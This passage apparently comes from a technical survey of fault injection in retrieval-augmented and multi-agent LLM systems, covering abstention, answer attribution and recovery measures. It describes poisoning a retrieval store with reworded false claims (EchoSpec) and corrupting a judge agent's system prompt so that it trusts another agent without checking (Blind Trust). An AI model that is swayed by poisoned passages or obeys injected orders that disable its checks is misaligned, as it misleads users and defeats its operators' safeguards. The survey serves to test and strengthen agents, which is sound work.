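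Retrieved documents made the models less likely to decline to answer. The share of questions they declined fell from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o. Some of this drop is desirable, since documents let a model answer questions that it otherwise couldn't. But when the documents lacked enough information to answer a question, the models tended to answer wrongly more often than they declined, especially when the question required several facts.

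The models also correctly answered 35–62% of the questions that had insufficient context. Some of these answers were lucky guesses, some came from the models' training, and some resulted from labelling errors. A system that abstained whenever the context was insufficient would lose all of these correct answers.

Joren and colleagues therefore combined the label with the model's own estimate of how likely its answer was to be right. A simple statistical model used both to predict the risk of a wrong answer, and the system abstained when that risk exceeded a chosen threshold. This increased accuracy on the questions the system answered by 2–10%, but made no difference for Gemma, a smaller Google model, on MuSiQue, where the label did not improve the prediction.

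The study compares different questions, however, and those with insufficient context may also be harder. Its models are now several generations old.

### The same question with its evidence removed

In October 2026, Chandradevan and colleagues avoided this problem by asking each question twice, once with a full collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages and once without the passages that could answer it. The table shows the results for 300 HotpotQA questions after the deletion. The search tool returned either its five best remaining passages or a short message that it had found nothing reliable.

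| Model | Abstains, given other passages | Wrong, given other passages | Abstains, given the message | Wrong, given the message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 41.3% | 55.0% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.7% | 48.7% | 80.3% | 15.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2.3% | 47.7% | 4.0% | 45.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.0% | 49.7% | 4.7% | 47.0% |

Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 almost never abstained. They had some reason to answer, because they got 28% and 41% of the questions right from memory when they received other passages. A model can't recall a shop's private rules from memory, so the test doesn't measure whether Opus would invent a refund period or admit that it didn't have one. The wrong-answer rates are upper limits, because the scoring program compared text and rejected some correct answers.

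For models that respond to such messages, an empty result is a much milder fault than a missing passage replaced by others. Averaged over Qwen3-8B, Haiku 4.5 and both sets of questions, the models abstained 21% of the time when the tool returned other passages instead and 70% of the time when it returned an empty list. Placing a warning above the other passages raised the abstention rate only from 21% to 24%.

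In these trials the researchers knew which passages were missing, but a real search tool would have to detect that itself. A detector based on search scores, tuned to reject at most 5% of answerable questions, caught 16% of the unanswerable ones in one set and 37% in the other. A language model that judged the passages caught 61% and 71%, but it also rejected 28% and 36% of the answerable questions.

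Newer models also abstain too rarely in a related test without retrieval. When *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) replaced the correct answer option with a wrong one, Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra abstained only about 11 percentage points more often, and six other models showed no clear change.

### Copies that crowd out the source

Retrieval can fail even when the right passage is still in the store. In *EchoSpec*, Yang, Zeng and Li (2026) added reworded copies of a false claim to a Wikipedia collection and left the true source in place. Eight copies overturned 58–73% of previously correct answers. The agents used fairly small models (3 to 32 billion parameters).

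The copies filled the top search results, and agents usually stopped searching once a passage stated an answer. In a closer look at three agents, they accepted the false claim in 70–85% of cases when they never retrieved the true source. When they did retrieve it, they accepted the claim in 25–34% of cases, no more often than with a single copy.

The refund agent's store could easily contain such copies. The old 60-day period might also appear in an FAQ, a newsletter and several email templates, and deleting the old policy document would not remove them.

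### Answers before any reading

Some agents see only short snippets of search results and must open a passage to read it in full. In *Before Reasoning Can Fail*, Roh and Han (2026) examined 12,000 runs of such agents, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini, and found 3,807 wrong answers. In 46.5% of these, the agent had answered without reading enough, often without opening a single passage. In another 21.4%, it was wrong despite having read at least one relevant passage. A further 11–13% fit both descriptions.

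Roh and Han then made the surrounding software reject any answer until the agent had opened a passage. GPT-5 mini, set to minimal reasoning, had answered 617 MuSiQue questions without opening a passage. The rule raised its accuracy on these questions from 22.5% to 37.4%. With more reasoning effort, the model usually read passages anyway, and the rule could lower accuracy. On one set of 100 questions, accuracy fell by 7 points because the extra reading used up the agent's permitted steps.

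The refund agent receives whole passages, so it can't skip opening them, but it could still act before it finishes investigating. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) found that tool-using agents did this in 37.0–66.9% of the runs in which they attempted an action. When they finished investigating first, at least 93.2% of actions succeeded in nine of the ten configurations.

Early answers also complicate fault injection, because a fault stays dormant if the agent never opens the passage that contains it. The log therefore has to record what the agent read as well as what the search returned.

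### Why retrieval strains FMEA

In an FMEA, the retriever's function might be defined as "return the passages closest to the message". A retriever can do this and still return nothing useful, which is a functional insufficiency. An engineer could redefine the function as "return the passages needed to answer", but success would then depend on the question, and nobody can list every question in advance.

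In an extreme case described in *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* (Odmark, Rubin and van der Vyver, 2026), a database index sometimes returned three or fewer stored reports for searches that should have matched dozens. The index was working as documented, but its method was unreliable for small collections. The team noticed only because supposedly identical runs gave different results.

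The effects column of a failure mode table is also hard to fill in, because a retrieval fault does not always lead to a wrong answer. Naveed and colleagues examined 1,500 ordinary runs and found at least one faulty stage in 551 of them, but 202 of those runs still ended with a correct answer. A model may be able to answer without the retrieved passages or with incomplete ones.

An agent may also recover from the fault by searching again. In *When Failures Propagate*, Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026) altered the evidence at one search step and then let the agent continue with a clean collection. Claude Haiku 4.5 still answered correctly in 82–84% of runs on three-step MuSiQue questions. Some agents search repeatedly by design. *FAIR-RAG* (Aghajani Asl, Asgari-Bidhendi and Minaei-Bidgoli, 2025) describes one that lists the facts a question requires, checks which are missing, and searches for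 them in up to three rounds.

"The search misses the policy" therefore needs two rows, one for when the policy is in the store and one for when it is absent. Another search may find a policy that is in the store, but more searches won't help if it is absent, so the second row should have a higher severity score.

### Keeping the fault in force

To test how an agent handles a missing policy, engineers have to keep that policy out of every search result. Chandradevan and colleagues used a filter that, on every search, deleted all passages from the articles that held the answer, about 30 per question, and any other passage that contained the answer's text. The search tool still returned a full list of results, so the list's length did not reveal the deletion.

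Yang and colleagues changed the collection instead. They hid the source passage, searched for the question, the answer and the passage itself, and repeated this until no remaining passage gave the answer.

An engineer could adapt these methods for the refund agent:

1. Copy the policy store and find every document that states the refund period, including email templates.
2. Delete the rule from all of them. To test an outdated version, change the period in all of them, because changing only some would create a conflict.
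3. Search the copy with many wordings, such as "broken kettle" and "money back after a month". If the rule turns up, return to step 2.
4. Use the altered copy for the whole run, and clear any search results or memories saved from earlier runs.
5. Log the passages from every search, and discard runs in which the rule still reached the model.
6. Run the same customer messages with the intact store for comparison.

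Step 1 needs more than an exact text search, because a search for "30 days" would miss "one month" and could pick up an unrelated page about delivery times. The test oracle also needs a rule for lucky guesses. If the policy is missing, the agent should pass the case to staff, so the oracle should count even a correct €40 refund as a failure.

### Past outcomes as documents

Some agents add their own documents to the store. Odmark and colleagues tested an agent that repairs faults in Kubernetes, software that runs programs across a group of servers. After each incident, the agent saves a report of what it did and whether that worked, and it retrieves similar reports when the next incident occurs. The researchers wanted to know whether the agent keeps improving as reports accumulate.

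The researchers injected three kinds of fault and ran the agent 20 times on each with retrieval and 20 times without. The agent's average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.801 with retrieval and 0.762 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The gain from retrieval was statistically significant for only one kind of fault, a missing entry in the stored credentials.

Another 360 runs limited how many stored reports the search could consider. The average effect of retrieval was −1.0 points with five reports, +1.9 with 15 and +3.9 with all of them, but none of these effects was statistically significant. The results don't establish that the benefit compounds as reports accumulate, but they don't rule out a small effect. The limit kept the most similar reports, which a newly installed agent might not have collected yet, so it only roughly imitates an agent gaining experience.

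The agent finds similar reports mostly for the kinds of incident it has already solved. An earlier analysis of its everyday work, which attributed a 19% improvement to retrieval, was therefore comparing familiar incidents with unfamiliar ones.

Similar reports can also lead the agent to the wrong repair. When a program had too little processor time, the search mostly returned incidents about too little memory, and the agent tended to raise the memory limit. It is unclear how much this hurt the agent's score. For this fault, retrieval raised the score by 9.1 points in the original test and lowered it by 3.1 in a repeat with twice as many runs, but neither change was significant.

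A fault could also persist after its cause is removed if the agent stores past outcomes. If the refund agent saves its decisions as examples, a refund granted on day 45 under the old policy could become a precedent for later customers, even after someone deletes that policy. Odmark and colleagues could check the servers to see whether a repair had worked, but a shop may never find out that a refund was undeserved. To test for persistent faults, engineers could add one wrong decision to the saved examples and count how many later decisions repeat it.

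## Corrupted messages and instructions among several agents

The refund agent has only one model. A larger shop might divide the job among an intake agent that reads the customer's message and looks up the order, a policy agent that decides whether the customer qualifies, and a payment agent that sends the money. They would write to each other in ordinary language. If the intake agent writes "delivered 12 days ago" when the record shows 42, the policy agent receives a readable message and approves a refund that violates the rules.

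The MAST taxonomy lists failures that occurred on their own in teams of agents. Engineers can also cause such failures deliberately by corrupting the messages between agents or the instructions that define each agent's job.

### Fifteen faults in three systems

Jia, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *MAS-FIRE*, injected 15 types of fault:

| Method | Faults | Example in the refund team |
|---|---|---|
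| change a prompt | unclear role, blind trust in another agent, contradictory instructions, vague instructions | the payment agent's instructions tell it to accept every decision unchecked |
| rewrite a reply with a language model | unworkable plan, missing key information, invented facts, wrong tool, wrong value in a tool call | "42 days" becomes "12 days" |
| rewrite a reply with ordinary code | lost memory, context beyond the model's effective limit, malformed tool call | the order lookup lacks a closing bracket |
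| reroute messages | message returned to its sender, message repeated many times, message sent to unrelated agents | the payment agent receives the same approval five times |

They tested three systems, each with GPT-5 and with DeepSeek-V3, a weaker model. MetaGPT imitates a software company. Its agents write programs in a fixed sequence and share a pool of messages. Table-Critic answers questions about tables. One of its agents, the judge, checks the reasoning behind each answer and starts a round of corrections if it finds an error. In Camel, one agent plays a user and another an assistant, and they look for products in a simulated online shop.

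### Repaired, but still wrong

The main measure is the robustness score:

robustness score = tasks completed with the fault / tasks completed without it

Three further measures follow what happens inside a run:

- detection = runs in which the system reacts to the fault / runs with the fault
- local repair = runs in which the reaction corrects the fault / runs with a reaction
- final success = runs that complete the task / runs with a reaction

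Suppose engineers corrupt the first lookup of the order in each of 200 conversations that the refund team handled correctly without faults. In one conversation, the lookup fails and the intake agent tells the policy agent that no order exists. The intake agent then notices the formatting mistake, repeats the lookup and receives the right record. But the policy agent has already refused the refund because of the first message, and nothing prompts it to reopen the case.

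Suppose the team reacts in 160 of the 200 conversations, and in those 160 it corrects the lookup 152 times and reaches the right decision 120 times. Detection is then 80% (160/200), local repair 95% (152/160) and final success 75% (120/160). If ten of the 40 conversations where the team didn't react also end correctly, the robustness score is 65% (130/200). At least 32 customers get a wrong decision even though the team repaired the fault.

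Jia and colleagues found a similar gap for faulty tool calls. The systems reacted to at least 85% of them and corrected every one they reacted to, but final success was as low as about 61%. Some of that loss may be unrelated to the faults, because each task ran only once per condition. If a system solves a task half the time and happened to solve it in the fault-free run, it would still fail half the time on a repeat without any fault. This matters most for Camel, which solved only 37.8% of its tasks with GPT-5 and 33.0% with DeepSeek-V3. A second fault-free run would have shown how much of the loss was ordinary variation.

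The robustness score can also overstate how well a weaker model performs. When Jia and colleagues blurred the agents' roles, Camel scored between 61.05% and 69.88%. Those figures match 58 successes out of 95 with GPT-5 and 58 out of 83 with DeepSeek-V3, so the system apparently completed the same number of tasks with either model.

### Pipelines, critics and filters

| Fault | Robustness score, MetaGPT | Robustness score, Table-Critic |
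|---|---|---|
| unworkable plan | 43.84% (DeepSeek-V3), 55.90% (GPT-5) | over 89% with both models |
| unclear role | 24–32% | 91% (DeepSeek-V3), 79% (GPT-5) |
| contradictory or vague instructions | at most 13.7% | 17–41% |
| repeated or misrouted messages | over 93% | not applicable |

MetaGPT's agents work in sequence, so a bad plan at the start can stop everything after it. With DeepSeek-V3, the system completed about 64 of the 146 tasks it had solved before. Table-Critic's judge can send bad work back. This plausibly explains the difference in results, but the two systems also did different tasks. MetaGPT's programs have to pass tests, while Table-Critic may still answer correctly despite a bad plan if the model can read the right cell.

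When a message lost important details, MetaGPT kept over 90% of its successes because later agents could look up those details in the shared pool. Camel, which has no such pool, kept about 67%.

The low scores for bad instructions are harder to interpret. One of the paper's examples replaces "Sort by revenue descending" with "Organize the data appropriately". Agents can't recover the missing requirement by checking with each other if none of them received it. The best response would be to ask the user, but some agents noticed the problem and had no way to ask. In such cases, a score based on completing the original task mostly measures how well the system guesses the missing requirement.

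Repeated and misrouted messages did little harm in MetaGPT because ordinary code removed duplicates and delivered messages only to the roles that needed them. The other two systems had no communication module in which to inject these faults. *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in tests of protective measures, adding software to suppress duplicates raised the success rate of runs with a duplicated message from zero to 100%.

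The refund team would need the same protection. If the policy agent's approval arrives twice, the payment agent may create a new idempotency key for the copy and pay again. The software should derive the key from the customer's case, so both copies produce the same key.

### An order to trust another agent

To test a fault they call Blind Trust, Jia and colleagues instructed the judge in Table-Critic to trust the answering agent without checking, then planted errors in that agent's reasoning. With GPT-5, the system still completed 6.32% of the tasks it had completed without the fault (about 22 of 348), compared with 70.61% with DeepSeek-V3 (about 221 of 313). MetaGPT and Camel completed no tasks under this fault with either model.

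Jia and colleagues attribute the difference to GPT-5 following instructions more strictly. Its judge obeyed the order and never started the corrections, while DeepSeek-V3's judge often ignored the order and checked anyway. The logs partly support this explanation, but one figure looks wrong. The paper reports that GPT-5's judge accepted the bad reasoning in about 93.68% of its failed cases, but that is exactly the share of all cases that failed (100 − 6.32). It is therefore unclear how many of those failures the judge itself let through.

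MetaGPT's results make another possible explanation less likely, namely that GPT-5 accepted the semantic faults more readily because GPT-5-mini, a smaller model from the same developer, wrote them. When facts invented by GPT-5-mini were inserted into MetaGPT, the system kept 45.34% of its successes with GPT-5 and only 23.29% with DeepSeek-V3. GPT-5 seems able to spot such errors when it hasn't been told not to look for them. Still, the reversal comes from one system and two models that newer ones have since replaced, so it doesn't show that stronger models are generally more fragile.

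The detection measure was 100% for Blind Trust in every system because Jia and colleagues count a changed system prompt as always triggering a response. It therefore doesn't show how often GPT-5's judge noticed the problem.

### Whose failure it was

The corrupted instruction was the fault, and the wrong answer was the system's failure. Whether the judge also failed depends on its specification. If the specification is the prompt, GPT-5's judge worked correctly and DeepSeek-V3's malfunctioned, although the malfunction led to the better result. If the specification is that the judge must catch wrong answers, GPT-5's judge failed and DeepSeek-V3's worked correctly.

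A model that ranks instructions by their source has no basis for rejecting the order to trust the answering agent, because that order was in the system prompt, where a developer's genuine orders would also be. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes such a ranking, a "Chain of Command" for choosing between conflicting instructions from OpenAI, developers and users.

The team therefore has to record the judge's purpose somewhere the injected fault cannot change it. Few teams seem to have such a document. According to *FLARE* (2026), a work on testing multi-agent systems, the intended behaviour is usually scattered across prompts, agent descriptions, code comments and configuration files. If a separate document requires the judge to compare every answer with the table, whoever changed the prompt is responsible for the Blind Trust failures. The model is also responsible only if the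 document requires agents to refuse orders to switch off a check.

In *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, Meiklejohn (2026) concludes from this experiment that designers want agents that can question what they receive. Jia and colleagues similarly recommend that agents stop or raise an alarm when instructions contradict each other. That is reasonable, but disobedience is useful only if it is selective. A judge that ignores a corrupted order might also ignore the shop's genuine order to send every refund above €200 to staff. To distinguish scepticism from unreliability, a test would need unusual but valid orders and a count of how often each model disregards them.

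As a simpler safeguard, a program can compare every agent's prompt with the approved copy before each run, as an operator can do with a model's weights. Because this check doesn't rely on the model's judgement, it would catch an altered prompt whichever model reads it, but it wouldn't catch a prompt that was badly written in the first place.

### Damaged replies from the model

AgentChaos, which Tan, Sun and colleagues presented at the software engineering conference ASE in 2026, injects faults by altering the model's replies before they reach the agent. Most agent software reaches its model over a network, so the tool can intercept the replies there without changing the agent's own code. It can return an error, a timeout, an empty reply, a reply cut to 30% of its length, garbled characters or the wrong data format.

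Each of these six faults can affect either the text of a reply or a tool call in the reply. The fault can occur once, on every call, on 30% of calls or on the first three calls. These options give 6 × 2 × 4 = 48 settings, and another 17 settings combine faults or place them at chosen steps.

The table gives the average fall in the share of programming tasks solved, in percentage points, on a benchmark called HumanEval:

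| System | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Seed-1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MapCoder (pipeline) | 48.61 | 49.32 | 46.48 | 46.76 |
| MAD (debate) | 24.20 | 18.26 | 17.73 | 19.11 |
| AutoGen (coder and program runner) | 19.44 | 21.42 | 15.38 | 20.00 |
| EvoMAC (repeated revision) | 18.48 | 23.53 | 19.87 | 20.55 |

Only MapCoder ranked the same with all four models, although the developers describe the whole ranking as identical. EvoMAC lost the least with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the second most with each of the other models. The result for MapCoder is still convincing because all four systems did the same tasks, MapCoder always lost at least twice as much as any other system, and switching its model changed the loss by less than three points. A single fault early in a pipeline could lower the success rate by up to 84 points.

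This result agrees with Jia and colleagues' finding about MetaGPT but doesn't extend to architectures in general. A fifth system, Mini-SE, lost only 0.87 points. However, it ran on a different and harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and a system that solves few tasks to begin with can't lose many points.

In the AgentChaos experiments, truncated replies did the most harm, while garbled text lowered scores by less than 7 points. These results contradict the developers' description of garbled and wrongly formatted replies as the most dangerous faults because they look like valid output. An agent can recognize that a string of broken characters is useless, but a plan that stops after its third step may look finished. The diagnostic methods tested identified truncation as the cause only 4.3% of the time.

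### A second path for the evidence

In an October 2026 study, Zhou and colleagues separated the effects of architecture from those of the task more cleanly. They gave the same 100 tasks, ranging from using websites to repairing software, to three arrangements of agents built in the same framework.

In the sequential arrangement, a planner instructs a worker, the worker sends its evidence to a verifier, and the verifier passes it to a final agent that makes the decision. The flat arrangement adds a link that carries the evidence directly from the worker to the final agent. In the hierarchical arrangement, a supervisor gives the worker its task and checks the result itself.

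Across 15,882 runs in which a fault reached its target, the flat arrangement completed 53.0% of tasks, the sequential one 3.3% and the hierarchical one 3.2%. In a matched set of runs, switching to the flat arrangement fixed 19.3–27.0% of the failures, while switching to another model fixed only 0.2–4.5%.

The size of the gap depends heavily on which faults were injected. Five of the six fault types in the main experiment damaged the evidence after it left the worker, and the extra link carried an undamaged copy. When the fault occurred before the worker had produced any evidence, the flat arrangement's advantage was below 0.7 points. When the researchers corrupted every path, the flat arrangement failed in all 18 runs. For some tasks, the scoring required the expected evidence as well as the right answer, so the 3% result looks worse than it would if only the answers counted.

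When evidence was damaged, agents without an intact copy rarely recovered it by themselves. They did so mainly when the task gave them another chance to look. In one set of website administration tasks, losing an observation was often harmless because the worker later read the page again, but losing the final evidence made the task fail in both arrangements that had a single path.

Hierarchy did no better than a simple sequence in Zhou and colleagues' study, whereas *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) found it the most robust of three structures. With faulty agents, accuracy in the 2024 study fell by 5.5 points in hierarchical systems, 10.5 in flat ones and 23.7 in linear ones. The two studies use the word "hierarchy" differently. In the 2024 study, the agent at the top compared several answers to the same sub-task, while Zhou and colleagues'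 supervisor received one worker's evidence over one link. Robustness seems to depend on whether the deciding agent has a second source, so an engineer drawing a fault tree should trace where each piece of information comes from rather than rely on the name of the architecture.

A second source also has to be independent of the first. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, tested six arrangements of agents on the same questions with three Qwen models. A factual error in one agent's input lowered average accuracy by about 2–4 points, while the same kind of error in the input shared by all the agents, another common-cause failure, lowered it by 16–27 points.

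Redundancy can also hide errors. In one of Zhou and colleagues' follow-up tests, the flat arrangement completed every task, but in 97.2% of the runs an agent had accepted incorrect evidence. Partial messages were especially hard to notice. In 76.2% of the failures they led to, there was no sign of a problem when the message arrived. In the runs with complete records, a lost evidence message never caused a silent failure.

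### Errors that a language model wrote

Jia and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to generate the text of at least seven of their 15 faults, including the unworkable plans, the invented facts and the vague instructions. They report a 99% success rate for injection, but this measures only whether the faults entered the system. They did not compare the faults with errors that agents make on their own.

Two studies of single models suggest that the difference between artificial errors and a model's own errors could matter. In one, *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained models to correct artificial errors in chains of reasoning. The models were much worse at correcting their own errors, even when the artificial ones covered similar mistakes. This is only indirect evidence, because the experiment concerned training models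 rather than testing agents.

*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often failed to correct errors in their own output that they could correct when the errors came from outside. The rate of this "blind spot" averaged 64.5%. An agent may therefore catch a planted error more easily in another agent's message than in its own earlier reply, so a fault model should specify where the error appears.

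*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examined natural errors in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but agents rarely acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of the runs. A response followed in 34 runs, usually a new plan or another attempt, but none removed the error completely.

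It is unfair to compare this with the very different result in MAS-FIRE, 100% local repair of faulty tool calls, because Wang and colleagues studied only failures. A run in which an agent fully corrected its mistake would probably have succeeded and so been left out of the sample. A language model also did the labelling, and no human checked the labels themselves. The types of error are a safer basis for comparison. Wrong decisions despite adequate information made up 42% of the natural faults, fabrications 26%, and faults in tools and other interfaces only 7%. Malformed tool calls, which the systems in MAS-FIRE repaired reliably, may therefore be a small part of what goes wrong.

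Some injected faults have natural counterparts. In ten of the 59 runs from one system, the managing agent gave its team a garbled or substituted version of the task, so the agents worked on the wrong question from the start. This resembles Jia and colleagues' corrupted instructions, except that no outsider had changed the instructions.

A separate scan by Wang and colleagues of 58 runs of another system also gives AgentChaos some support. Twenty-six runs crashed when the model provider's content filter rejected a request. In 25 of those, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written.

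Logs like these could supply better faults. An engineer could insert an incorrect message from the logs into one set of runs and a GPT-5-mini version of the same mistake into another, then compare how often the next agent detects the error. If the rates differ widely, researchers would need to correct the recovery figures from model-written faults before using them in a safety argument.

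## What a fault-injection test proves about an agent

A customer asks an airline's agent to move a flight. The booking tool returns "success", but engineers have blocked the change, so the old reservation still stands. In one run, the agent confirms the new flight to the customer and only then looks up the reservation. In another, it looks up the reservation first, finds the old flight, and confirms the new one anyway.

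In an example from *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026), one agent trusted a tool that it had no particular reason to doubt, while another disregarded a record that contradicted the tool. A test that counts false statements would score the two runs the same. But an instruction to check every change might help the first agent, which spoke before checking, and would not help the second, which had already checked.

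### Before, after or never

The injected assertion is the false claim that the fault presents to the agent, here that the flight has changed. Counterevidence is whatever the agent has seen that refutes this claim. To be valid, it must come from a source at least as authoritative as the faulty reply, concern the same reservation and request, and be unaffected by the fault. It must also contradict the claim when combined with what the agent already knows.

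The last condition excludes a lot of material that is merely relevant. Suppose a fault changes a kettle's colour in an order from red to blue. The agent can't use a product list that shows both colours to refute the change until it knows which product number the customer ordered.

First use is the first message or action after the fault in which the agent depends on the disputed fact, whether it gets the fact right or wrong. The agent adopts the fault in a run if it treats the false claim as true at least once. Looking something up to check the claim doesn't count as adoption.

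| When the counterevidence appears | What adoption shows |
|---|---|
| before first use | the agent relied on the false claim despite contrary evidence |
| after first use | the agent acted before it had seen any contrary evidence |
| never | the agent acted and never came across the evidence |

An agent can't fairly be blamed for overlooking evidence it had no way to get. He and colleagues therefore admit a case only if they can demonstrate at least one legal path to the counterevidence before first use. The path may use only the agent's own tools, permissions and information, and they keep a recorded run as proof. For the refund agent, a wrong delivery date in the order record would meet this requirement if the agent could also query the courier, but not if no other tool could show the correct date.

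### The false success message in 141 runs

The October 2026 study covers four faults in simulated retail and airline services, with 30 cases of each fault. It tested five models: two from DeepSeek, two from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. Each model ran a case with the fault only if it had already solved the same task without one. This gave 1,191 runs with a fault, and the main analysis uses one run per case and model.

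| Fault | Where the contradiction is | Counterevidence before first use | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| return date moved too early | outbound flight in the same record | 149 of 149 | 149 of 149 |
| payment type switched | payment ID in the same record | 150 of 150 | 89 of 150 |
| wrong option for an ordered item | product record | 40 of 91 | 47 of 58, without control cases |
| change blocked but reported as a success | reservation, if the agent reads it again | 57 of 141 | 101 of 141 |

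The clearest failure involved the return dates. The record contained a return date that didn't fit the outbound flight, and every agent accepted it in every run. Evidence in the model's input apparently doesn't always affect what the model does.

The blocked change is harder to interpret. Agents adopted the false claim in 72% of runs, which sounds as if they mostly ignored the evidence. Sorting the runs by when the evidence appeared gives a different picture:

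| When the agent saw the unchanged reservation | Runs | Adoptions |
|---|---|---|
| before first use | 57 | 17 |
| after first use | 27 | 27 |
| never | 57 | 57 |

Only 17 of the 101 adoptions happened despite contrary evidence. In the other 84 runs, the success message was the agent's only evidence when it first used the claim, so adoption was almost inevitable. The 72% mostly measures how often agents failed to check in time.

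Even the 17 out of 57 (30%) depends heavily on which models are in the sample. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna saw the unchanged reservation before first use in all 29 of its runs and adopted the claim once. The other four models supplied only 28 such runs, 25 of them from DeepSeek's Flash model, and adopted the claim in 16. DeepSeek-V4-Pro adopted the claim in all 30 of its runs but never saw the counterevidence, so the test can't show whether it would have ignored it.

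He et al. also removed an interface cue that encouraged agents to reread the reservation. Across 115 matched pairs of runs, adoption rose from 76 runs to all 115, and the runs in which the agent saw the evidence before first use fell from 54 to zero. The models were the same, so an adoption rate describes a model together with its tools' interface. A company that rewrites its tool messages would have to measure the rate again.

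In another check, the researchers made the reservation agree with the false message, so nothing contradicted it. Adoption rose from 47 of the 56 pairs to all 56, so the contradiction had apparently protected the agent in nine pairs. These matched comparisons are better evidence than the table above, because models that check first may also differ in other ways from those that don't.

### Preventing, revising and repairing

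A benchmark might count a run as a recovery if the agent no longer makes the false claim at the end. By that measure, 26 of the 27 runs in which the evidence came late were recoveries. In the 17 runs in which the agent adopted the claim despite earlier evidence, it still endorsed the claim at the end of 14.

This score would reward agents for correcting a mistake that checking earlier could have prevented. By then, the customer has already read the false confirmation and may have cancelled a hotel because of it. Late evidence also doesn't always lead to a correction. With the wrong item option, 20 of 32 agents that saw the evidence late still endorsed the false value at the end.

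Revising a belief also leaves the damage in place. An agent that takes back its confirmation still has not moved the flight. If the refund agent pays €80 instead of €40 and then apologises, the shop is still missing €40. Engineers can judge prevention by what the agent did at first use and revision by its last statement, but to judge repair they have to check the booking system or the payment records. He and colleagues measured prevention and revision but not repair.

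### What classical testing left out

In classical software testing, a dormant fault causes a failure only if an input makes the program execute the faulty code, the code corrupts the program's data, and the corrupted data reaches an output (Voas and Miller, *Improving the Software Development Process Using Testability Research*). *PIE* (Voas, 1992), named after propagation, infection and execution, presents a way to estimate the chance that each condition is met.

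To measure execution, testers run the program on random inputs and count how often it reaches a given line. To measure infection, they alter the line and count how often the resulting data differ, which happens 345 times in 1,000 in one of Voas and Miller's examples. To measure propagation, they overwrite a value partway through a run and count how often the output changes, which happens 3 times in 10 in another example. If half of all inputs reached the line, the chance that one test reveals a fault in that line would be roughly 0.5 × 0.345 × 0.3, or 5%.

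The false success message meets the conditions for execution and infection as soon as it enters the model's input, and the agent's adoption of it is a form of propagation. The classical scheme doesn't cover what else the program could have looked up. An ordinary program's lookups are written into its code, so the tester knows in advance what it will read, whereas an agent chooses its lookups during the run. In SSCBench, 11 of 89 groups of repeated runs with the same case and model differed in when the evidence appeared or whether it appeared at all.

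Voas and Miller recommend that program modules return more of their internal state, because hiding it, as programmers usually prefer to do, also hides faults. This older advice applies well to agents' tools. A booking tool, for example, could return the stored reservation with every success message. The agent would then always have the evidence before first use, although the return dates suggest it might still overlook that evidence.

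### Finding the step where a run went wrong

All these counts depend on a test oracle that can find adoption and first use in a long record. Three human reviewers who knew which fault to look for could do this, labelling 120 runs with a kappa of 0.97 on adoption. Automated diagnosis was much less reliable. A language model that judged the runs without information about the fault found the exact step of the first false reliance in 34% of adopted runs. This rose to 49% when the model had an explanation of what would refute the claim. The best general tool, an adapted version of AgentRx, reached 51%.

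That tool's detection rate also varied widely with the timing of the counterevidence. It detected 93% of adoptions when the counterevidence came before first use, 90% when it came after, and only 9% when it never appeared and the run looked normal from start to finish. If these rates applied to the 101 adoptions of the false success message, the tool would find about 45. Adoptions made despite earlier counterevidence would then appear to be 35% of the total instead of 17%. The tool also reported adoption in 16 of 30 runs where the agent had encountered a fault but not adopted it.

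Explaining a failed run raises similar problems. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) built the Who&When benchmark from 184 failures of 127 multi-agent systems. They define the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The best method for naming the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time. The best method for naming the step was right 14.2% of the time, compared with an average of about 11.6% for random guessing. The human experts who labeled the failures were unsure of 15–30% of their labels.

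Newer models do better. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 found the step that caused the failure in 55.2% of failures from automatically generated systems and 29.3% of those from a hand-built one. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026), which uses a later version of the benchmark, leaves out single-agent runs because methods already diagnose nearly all of them.

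High scores should be compared with a baseline, however. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) found that a rule that always picks the last step as the error, without reading anything, was right 67–96% of the time on its customer-service data. In most of those failures the agent gave up, and the labelling convention places the error where the agent stopped. Replaying 596 failed runs showed that only 66 had a step after which success was no longer possible, and on those 66 the last-step rule did little better than chance.

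*AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that checks failed runs for broken rules and passes them to a language model as evidence. In a test on 170 failed runs, the tool found the exact critical step in 36% to 82% of runs, depending on the system. The 82% comes from a system with a median of three steps per run, where a language model without the tool reached 80%. In customer-service runs, which had a median of 36 steps, the tool raised accuracy from 30% to 43%. It sometimes identified a symptom instead of the cause. In one run, an agent continued as if it had downloaded a PDF when it had not, and the tool pointed to a content filter that stopped the work much later.

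Engineers know which fault they injected, which should make diagnosis easier in one respect. In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether five models could diagnose faults without that information. They used 275 records of multi-agent runs, 250 with one of ten faults and 25 without. The best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, named the right fault in 24.8% of faulty runs, the right component in 31%, and both in 22%. It usually recognised a tool that returned an error. The other four models were small, so the benchmark doesn't show what the strongest current models could do.

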